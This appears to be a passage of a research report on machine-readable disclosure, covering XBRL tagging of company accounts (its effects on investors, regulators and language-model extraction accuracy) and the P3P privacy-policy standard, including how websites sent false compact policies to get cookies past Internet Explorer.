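The SEC hoped that tags would help smaller investors, who can't afford a research department to collect figures. If tags do help them, trading should change around the day a company files its annual report.

Blankespoor, Miller and White (2014) compared companies that had to start tagging with similar companies that didn't yet, before and after the rule took effect. They measured the bid-ask spread, the gap between the price at which dealers will buy a share and the price at which they will sell it. Dealers widen this gap when they fear that the other party knows more than they do. Around annual reports, spreads widened for the tagged companies relative to the others. Trading also fell, particularly small trades. The researchers' explanation is that larger investors had the skills and software to use the new data and smaller ones did not, so the tags increased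 the larger investors' advantage. The effect seemed to weaken somewhat in later years.

Bhattacharya, Cho and Kim (2018), in *Leveling the playing field between large and small institutions*, left individuals out and compared professional investors with one another. Their database showed which institution had placed each order, and they classed an institution as large if it was in the top quarter by value traded that year. For each institution and company, they calculated abnormal trading as

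*A* = (*V*₃ − *V*₉) / *V*₁₂

Here *V*₃ is the average daily value of the company's shares that the institution traded in the three days around the filing, *V*₉ is the average for the nine days before that, and *V*₁₂ is the average for all twelve days. An institution that usually trades $1 million a day but $2 million a day around the filing has an *A* of 1/1.25, or 0.8.

After companies began to tag their accounts, *A* rose more for small institutions than for large ones. Small institutions also gained on large ones in how much of their trading they did soon after the filing, how likely they were to increase their trading, and how far the shares they bought or sold moved in their favour over the following days. For the most complex reports, the advantage was larger on three of the five measures.

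The main sample ran from 2007 to 2010, but almost all its tagged reports date from 2010, when 286 of 843 companies tagged theirs, up from 13 of 949 in 2009. Anything else that made small institutions more active in 2010, such as the recovery from the financial crisis, could therefore look like an effect of tagging. To test for this, Bhattacharya and colleagues repeated the analysis for the days when companies announced their annual earnings, before the tagged report came out. Small institutions made no gains on those days. Institutions that rarely traded showed no effect either, as one would expect if the cause was faster access to the report. The evidence for an effect of tagging is thus fairly strong, at least for the large companies that had to tag first. An extension to 2012 gave similar results, but it had to use broker size as a proxy for institution size.

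Both papers could be right, because they compare different people. A small investment firm has staff who understand accounts but perhaps nobody to type them into a spreadsheet, and tags remove the need for that typing. A large firm may already have its own system, as Morgan Stanley did. An individual in 2010 lacked the software and often the training.

The evidence is weaker for individual investors than for institutions. Blankespoor and her colleagues identified small investors by trade size, a method that Bhattacharya and colleagues argue had become unreliable by the mid-2000s because institutions split their orders into small pieces. That objection doesn't affect the result for spreads. *Responses of Small and Large Investors to XBRL disclosure to the SEC* found that both groups reacted negatively to tagged filings in the first two years and positively in the third, and attributes the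 change to better data. The SEC cites a 2019 study by Kim, Li and Liu, which found that tagging had reduced individual investors' disadvantage. Any early harm to individuals has probably faded.

### From the tag to a number on a website

Most individuals who benefit from tagged accounts don't know it. Data companies download the tags, check them and sell the figures, which sites such as Yahoo Finance then show as ordinary numbers. XBRL US (2018) told the SEC that individual investors gain when the sites they already use get data faster and about more companies, even if those investors never open a tagged file.

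Data vendors are the first to save work when companies tag their accounts. Adrien Cloutier of Morningstar told XBRL US (2020) that extracting data takes at least 20 minutes from a web document, about 30 from a good PDF and about 50 from an image. Ghai of Calcbench said that XBRL makes data on small companies as available as data on large ones. XBRL US promotes the format and Calcbench's business depends on it, so neither is a neutral source, although both vendors should know their own costs.

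CFA Institute describes a research newsletter that wanted seven figures from each S&P 500 company, to work out how much profit the companies were keeping abroad to avoid US tax. Two analysts spent a total of about 80 hours finding the 3,500 figures and typing them in. With tags, one person could do it in one working day.

An analyst has to spend some of that day checking the tags. Morsfield told *CFO* that some companies had invented their own tags for almost the same disclosure, the profits a company leaves abroad or brings home, when standard ones existed. An analyst who misses these tags will report a total that is too low.

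Calcbench itself used the notes of 1,650 companies to estimate that a change in accounting rules would add about $586 billion of lease debt to their balance sheets. Without tags, few people would have read 1,650 lease notes to get that figure. Anyone who sees such a total in a newspaper benefits indirectly from the tags.

The Dutch bank ING provides the clearest evidence that somebody values tagged accounts. In 2015 it offered small and medium-sized businesses a discount on loan applications if they supplied accounts in this format, and by 2017 it charged extra to customers who filed on paper. ING gave up money to get data that its software could read. Data vendors have a similar motive, because their customers pay them for accurate figures. No customer pays a social media platform to read an AI mark and show it to viewers, and the notice may reduce the platform's views.

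### The regulator as a reader

SEC staff use three in-house programs to analyze tagged accounts. The first shows a company's main figures and highlights those that may be high-risk. The second lets staff search for a disclosure across many companies, or follow changes in one company's footnotes from year to year. The third builds on the SEC's public viewer for Inline XBRL, and can pick out custom tags and sort figures by scale.

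The SEC told Congress that violations would have been much harder to find and pursue without machine-readable data. Its short list of examples names an action in August 2023 against two Colombian financial companies, and charges in October 2024 against four companies, including Unisys, over their cybersecurity disclosures. Staff analysed machine-readable data in both investigations, but the SEC doesn't explain whether the data raised the first suspicion or only saved time later. The cases show that enforcement staff use the data, but not how many violations would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

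Tags also help regulators with more routine work. Staff at the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, have used them in more than 200 research projects. Denmark's business authority collects tagged accounts from about 240,000 private companies, too many for anyone to read. CFA Institute reported in 2018 that the authority was testing whether software could learn from past failures to warn owners that their companies were in trouble. Analysing accounts in bulk this way resembles the bulk use of watermarks that Susser and colleagues favour.

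### Companies that write for machines

Programs also read the parts of a report that have no useful tags. Some investors' software scores the wording of a whole report for signs of good or bad news. Machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

Companies have adapted their reports to machine readers. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) estimated each company's machine readership from machine downloads of its filings and the share of its owners equipped to use AI. Companies with more machine readers published reports that were easier for software to process and used fewer words that software scores as negative.

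This pattern alone might only mean that companies that write more positively attract more machine readers. So Cao and colleagues used two events that changed how software judges words. In 2011 the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial writing rather than in everyday English. The list gave companies writing for machines a much clearer idea of which words to avoid. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that takes a word's context into account. Cao and colleagues interpret the changes around these events as evidence that machine readers caused the fall in negative wording.

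A company can improve its tone score by removing a word without fixing the problem it described, so investors who rely on these scores have reason to worry. Tagged figures are harder to improve this way because they have to match the audited numbers on the page, but a company could still make an awkward figure harder to find by giving it a custom tag.

Machine readers can also lead companies to disclose more. Blankespoor (2019), in *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice*, found that companies put more numbers in their footnotes when the XBRL rules took effect. A plausible reason is that a detail on page 90 is hardly worth disclosing if nobody will find it, and tags make it easy to find. Machine readers can therefore bring investors both more figures and more flattering prose.

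### Language models and the missing "in millions"

Language models can read both the prose and the tags in company accounts, and researchers have tested which they read more accurately. Farr, Johnson, Markelevich and Montecinos took a random sample of 5,000 annual reports from 2014 to 2023 and gave them to a model with no special training as plain text, as a web page or as XBRL. They then asked it for 26 standard figures, such as total assets. Markelevich (2025) gives the error rates by section, and Lugo (2026), in *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds*, gives the overall rates.

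| Share of answers that were wrong | Plain text | Web page | XBRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures from the main statements | 16.99% | 14.70% | 9.46% |
| Figures from the notes | 29.19% | 28.45% | 7.37% |
| All figures | 18.24% | 15.75% | 9.19% |
| Wrong scale only | 8.16% | 5.81% | 0.11% |

Moving from the web page to XBRL cut the total error rate by 6.56 percentage points, and 5.70 of those points came from fewer errors of scale (the last row). To read Tesla's "1,052" correctly on the page, the model has to find the words "in millions" elsewhere in the table, whereas the tagged data give the value in dollars. Apart from errors of scale, the model did about as well with the web page (9.9% wrong) as with the tags (9.1% wrong).

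Tags cut the error rate for figures from the notes by about three-quarters, but this apparent exception rests on little evidence. Judging from the overall averages, the notes supplied only about a tenth of the answers, or two or three of the 26 kinds of figure. These were standard items that most companies report, such as current income tax expense. Companies create most of their custom tags in the notes, and the test doesn't show how well a model handles those.

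Company tagging errors can't explain most of the remaining 9.19%. Errors detected by XBRL US's rules suggest that roughly four tagged items in 10,000 are wrong, and even a rate ten times higher would explain less than half a percentage point. Most of the mistakes must come from the model, for example when it picks the figure for the wrong year or for one part of the business. Such errors are hard to spot because the wrong answer is a real number from the report. Invented figures were rarer, at under 2% when the model was given the filing.

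### Will better models make tags unnecessary?

The test suggests that part of the case for tags will weaken. A more capable model should reliably notice "in millions" at the top of a table, and apart from errors caused by missing that label, the tags gave the tested model little advantage overall. Progress hasn't been smooth. Markelevich told Lugo that a newer version of Google's Gemini made more mistakes in some areas, especially with web pages. Still, models have improved a great deal, and the error rates in the table are a poor guide to how the best ones perform now.

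Some AI products already seem to ignore the tags. XBRL International, the organisation behind the format, tested Perplexity, an AI search service, and described the results in *Beyond the Hype*. As far as it could tell, Perplexity used only the human-readable part of SEC filings and other people's analysis. It gave the correct figure for Microsoft's current assets but had problems elsewhere. XBRL International has an interest in finding fault, but its tests show that the newest AI tools won't necessarily use tags even if every filing has them.

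However good language models become, tags will still let a simple program look up one figure across 5,000 companies and get the same answer every time. Without tags, a model has to read 5,000 long reports, and it may read one of them differently the next time. The SEC points to new connections that let a language model query an XBRL database directly. A user asks in ordinary English how two companies' cash flows compare, the model turns the question into a search, and the database returns the numbers. The model doesn't have to copy figures out of tables, which is where it made most of its mistakes in the test. These connections also make the tags useful to people who couldn't have written the search themselves. The lack of easy tools was one of the main complaints in 2012.

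A tag also records the company's view of what a number means, so readers don't have to rely on a model's interpretation. If Tesla tags "1,052" as leasing revenue, it has told the SEC so, and SEC staff can write to Tesla if the tag is wrong.

Models could also help find errors in the tags by reading each figure from the page and comparing it with the tagged value. This is useful only if the model rarely misreads. At the rough rate of four wrong tags in 10,000, a model that misreads one figure in 100 would raise about 104 alarms per 10,000 figures, only four of them for real tagging errors, and an accountant would soon stop checking them. A model that misreads one figure in 10,000 would raise about five alarms, four of them real. With that accuracy, the SEC could check every filing's tags against the figures on its pages the day it arrived, and could catch the consistent errors of scale that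 today's arithmetic checks can't detect.

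## Machine-readable privacy policies: the case of P3P

SEC staff can write to a US company to tell it that it has tagged its accounts incorrectly. Website privacy policies also had a machine-readable version for some years. A very widely used browser read it automatically, but no authority checked it.

*Necessary But Not Sufficient* (Cranor, 2012) cites an estimate that a person would need 244 hours a year to read, once each, the privacy policies of all the sites she visits. Lorrie Cranor, a computer scientist, helped design the proposed remedy, the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P). The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published it in 2002. A site would publish its privacy policy as code, and the browser would compare that code with the user's settings and warn her of a mismatch.

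*The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues, 2006) illustrates this with an imaginary shopper, Claudia, who wants a warning whenever a site asks for her telephone number. She browses a shop's catalogue without interruption because the policies for those pages match her settings. At the checkout, her browser fetches a policy that covers telephone numbers, and a message pops up that lets her continue or cancel. If she had asked for a warning only when a shop passes her number on or uses it for something other than her order, she would have seen no message, because this shop does neither.

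The comparison works only if every site describes itself in the same terms. A full P3P policy therefore uses a fixed vocabulary of 17 categories of data, 12 purposes, six kinds of recipient and five retention periods. Companies wanted to distinguish many kinds of sharing, and Cranor once counted about three dozen proposed kinds of recipient. When she later built tools for ordinary users, she found no use in showing them more than three kinds.

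### Seven tokens and a cookie

The version of P3P that most people had in their browsers did much less than Claudia's. Microsoft (2001) announced that Internet Explorer 6 would use the standard to filter cookies, the small pieces of data that a site stores in a browser and gets back later. An advertising company with a banner on a page can set a "third-party" cookie and use it to recognise the same browser on every other site that shows its banners.

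To decide quickly, the browser read a compact policy instead of the full one. The compact policy was a short string of codes, called tokens, sent with the cookie. *Privacy in Internet Explorer*, Microsoft's guide for web developers, gives the example of a fictional airline that sends the tokens CAO PSA CONi OTR OUR DEM ONL.

| Token | What the airline declares |
|---|---|
| CAO | Customers can see their contact details and some of the other information it holds on them |
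| PSA | It analyses people's habits under an ID code, without their names |
| CONi | It contacts people to market things, other than by telephone, if they have opted in (the "i") |
| OTR | It shares data with companies that answer to it but may have different privacy practices |
| OUR | It uses data itself or through firms working for it |
| DEM | It collects demographic data, such as gender |
| ONL | It collects e-mail addresses or similar contact details |

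Internet Explorer classed a cookie as "unsatisfactory" if its string had at least one token from each of these lists:

- **Identifying data:** PHY (physical contact details), ONL, GOV (government ID numbers), FIN (finances)
- **Uses and recipients, with no "i" for opt-in or "o" for opt-out:** SAM, OTR, UNR, PUB, IVA, IVD, CON, TEL, OTP

At the default setting, the browser refused unsatisfactory third-party cookies, and also any third-party cookie that came with no compact policy.

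The airline's string contains ONL and OTR, so the browser would refuse its cookie on other companies' pages. But the airline's full policy shows that it shares only demographic data, not e-mail addresses. The compact form combines everything in one list, so the airline appears to share the addresses too. Microsoft's guide recommends using two cookies with separate strings, CAO PSA OTR DEM and CAO CONi ONL OUR, both of which the browser would accept.

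The browser looked only for bad combinations of tokens. It did not check whether the tokens were real or whether any were missing, so it also accepted nonsense policies.

| What a third party sends with its cookie | Result at the default setting |
|---|---|
| No compact policy | Refused |
| The airline's accurate string | Refused |
| The airline's two separate strings | Accepted |
| "AMZN", a token that Amazon made up | Accepted |
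| Google's sentence beginning "This is not a P3P policy!" | Accepted |

### Who adopted it

Cranor, Egelman and colleagues (2007), in *P3P Deployment on Websites*, found full P3P policies on 10% of the sites in the top 20 results of typical searches and 21% of those in shopping searches. Of 75 popular commercial sites, 21 had one. Adoption rose between 2003 and 2006 among more than 5,000 sites that they checked in both years. Adoption was strongest among online shops and US government sites. A 2002 law on electronic government required federal agencies to publish machine-readable policies.

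By Cranor's account, about a third of the most popular sites eventually adopted P3P. Some companies wanted to be seen as leaders on privacy, but most adopters wanted to stop Internet Explorer 6 from blocking their cookies. That explains why compact policies spread further than the full policies they were supposed to summarise. In 2010, 48 of the 100 most-visited sites sent a compact policy, but only seven of those also had the valid full policy that the standard requires.

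The W3C working group closed in 2006 for lack of industry participation, and W3C formally retired the specification in 2018.

### What the Carnegie Mellon researchers found

For *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) collected compact policies from 33,139 websites in August 2010. They couldn't investigate what each company did with its data, so they wrote software to look for faults in the policies themselves. It flagged tokens that don't exist, policies that lacked a required kind of token, and contradictions, such as a site declaring both that it holds no identifying data and that it does telemarketing.

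The software found at least one error on 11,176 sites, or 34%. Missing tokens were the most common error, found on 19% of all sites, and 12% had invalid tokens. The sample was not random, and a few hosting companies were heavily represented in it. Six domains accounted for 40% of the faulty strings. Counting each domain once lowers the error rate to 24%.

Many errors look accidental. Some sites wrote OPT instead of OTP, and others used CUS, which appeared only in early drafts of the standard. Microsoft's own website used CUS, and Microsoft's *SYSK 192*, a post for developers, explained it as if it were valid. Even the imaginary airline's string would fail the researchers' test, because it has no token for how long the airline keeps the data.

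Other errors are hard to explain as slips. Facebook's string in 2009 was the single word HONK. Thousands of sites had identical strings, and Leon and colleagues used a search engine to trace the most common ones to their sources. One, CAO PSA OUR, appeared on 2,756 sites, only 31 of which had a full policy. It came from a Microsoft support page, which offered it as a fix for a fault that made Internet Explorer treat part of a site's own page as a third party.

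The most copied string came from a 2002 blog post on the publisher O'Reilly's site. The post recommended it for getting cookies past any privacy setting. The string appeared on 4,360 sites, 12 of which had a full policy. It is correctly formed, so the software counted it as error-free. The researchers looked for the privacy policies of 30 sites that used it. They could find no readable policy for half of these sites, and none of the policies they did find properly matched the string. If all 4,360 copies were false, the share of faulty sites would rise from 34% to 47%.

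There is strong evidence that many sites copied tokens to keep their cookies from being blocked, but it is weaker evidence that they wanted to track people. A developer whose customers kept losing their shopping baskets could have pasted in Microsoft's fix without knowing that it was a statement about privacy.

### Why false statements paid

At its default setting, Internet Explorer would have accepted all but 381 of the 33,139 strings in the sample (99%), so in practice it mostly checked whether a site had sent a string at all. A company could lose its cookie by sending an accurate string, as the airline would, but never by sending a meaningless one. Cranor thinks Facebook's cookies would probably have failed the check if the company had described its practices accurately, because it offered no way to opt out of tracking.

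Customers rarely noticed P3P. The browser's menus did not mention it, and users had to click a small icon of an eye to see which cookies the browser had blocked. Cranor asked hundreds of people at her talks about P3P and the icon, and outside groups of privacy experts almost nobody recognised either. A journalist or customer might notice a lie in a readable privacy policy, but almost nobody read compact policies.

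Certifiers and regulators did little to check P3P policies either. Of the 391 sites with compact policies that were certified by TRUSTe, a company that reviewed websites' privacy practices, 134 had errors in those policies. TRUSTe acknowledged that P3P wasn't part of its routine review. Regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against deceptive ones, but by June 2012 no regulator had publicly done so. A group of customers sued Amazon in 2011. A judge dismissed the case, largely because they hadn't alleged any harm, but let them pursue one claim after they revised their complaint.

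In January 2002, before the P3P standard was final, Cranor (2002) argued against a proposal to send the browser an acceptable string plus an extra token that meant, in effect, "just kidding". She warned that the FTC would probably consider this deceptive. Google later did much the same thing with a sentence sent in place of a policy. People could read that it wasn't a policy, but the browser treated it as one.

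According to AdExchanger's *Google Responds to Microsoft Accusations About Bypassing IE Privacy Setting*, Google argued in its defence that Microsoft's rules broke modern features such as "Like" buttons and that the system was "widely non-operational". The airline example supports the first claim, since the compact form did misrepresent some harmless practices. But Google could have sent no string and accepted that the browser would block its third-party cookies.

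### Would better software have saved it?

P3P's defenders blame outside factors, such as limited browser support, more than its design. Internet Explorer and Netscape 7 supported it, but Firefox, Safari and Chrome never did. *Experts say P3P lacks transparency* (2010), published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports similar complaints about partial browser support. Support from more browsers would have given sites more reason to adopt P3P, but also more reason to lie in their policies if those browsers had filtered cookies in the same way as the existing ones.

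A stricter browser would have caught some of the false policies. Microsoft's *Strict P3P Validation* (2013) describes an option in Internet Explorer 10 and 11 that rejects any string containing an invalid token. It would have blocked AMZN and Google's sentence, but users had to turn it on in the advanced settings. It would also have made mistakes on the 2010 sample. All 7,116 copies of the two popular strings would have passed, because those strings contain only real tokens. Another 5,295 sites would have been rejected only because they had a stray "a" after the token CUR, which doesn't change its meaning.

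The strongest point made by P3P's defenders is that it allowed better tools for users. Cranor and others built a search engine, Privacy Finder, that read full P3P policies and put a small privacy meter beside each result. They invited 89 people to a laboratory to buy two items with their own credit cards, and arranged for the shops with the best privacy policies to charge the most. Most people who saw no meters bought from the cheapest shop, but a significant number of those who saw them paid extra for privacy, especially for the more sensitive item. The meters worked best when people saw them before visiting a shop. So a machine-readable policy could affect what people did if a program displayed its contents clearly at the right moment.

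An early version of that approach showed a red bird beside sites whose policies conflicted with the user's preferences and nothing beside sites without a P3P policy. Users tended to think the sites with red birds were worse than those that had disclosed nothing, so sites were penalized for disclosing their policies. The researchers replaced the birds with the meter. Similarly, viewers trusted unlabelled pictures slightly more when other pictures carried AI labels.

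A final defence of P3P is that no law backed it. Its designers never claimed that software could make sites follow their stated policies, and the specification leaves enforcement to laws and self-regulation. Some privacy advocates opposed P3P from the start because they thought industry was using it to delay such laws.

### A signal in the other direction

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is a browser or add-on setting that sends each site the same simple signal, asking it not to sell or share the visitor's personal information. California and at least six other US states do require sites to honour the signal. California's Attorney General began enforcing this in 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that was partly over ignoring the signal. From January 2027, California will also require browsers to offer such a setting, which addresses the lack of browser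 support that P3P's defenders complained about.

Do Not Track, an earlier signal, shows what enforcement adds to GPC better than P3P does, because P3P differs from GPC in too many other ways. Like GPC, Do Not Track was sent from the user to the site, and it was about as simple. Several browsers offered it, but few sites honored it, since no law required them to. The comparison is imperfect because W3C spent nearly a decade failing to get agreement on a Do Not Track standard, whereas state laws define what a site must do when it receives GPC. Still, it suggests that companies that lose money by obeying a simple signal won't obey it unless the law requires it, though it doesn't show how many sites obey GPC today.

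The lesson applies only in part to P3P. A GPC signal expresses a visitor's wish, so nobody has to check whether it is true, whereas a P3P policy describes a site's own conduct, and the site may gain by lying. A regulator can test GPC by visiting a site with the signal on and watching whether data still flows to advertisers. To test a P3P policy, the regulator would have to find out what the company does with the data on its own computers. The law could easily have dealt with invalid strings such as HONK and AMZN, but proving that a plausible policy was false would have taken an investigation.

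AI marks carry information from the maker to the audience, as P3P policies did, but some of the duties around them are as easy to test as compliance with GPC. Anyone can generate a picture and look for the mark, or upload a marked picture and see whether the platform shows a notice. The incentives also differ from P3P's, because an AI label may shrink a creator's audience, which gives her more reason to remove a mark than to forge one. The marks that California will require from new cameras in 2028 are closer to P3P. If platforms treat camera pictures as more trustworthy, someone with a fake picture of a flood gains by attaching a camera mark to it. A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake than four letters in a header, but a camera will also sign a photograph of a fake picture on a screen.
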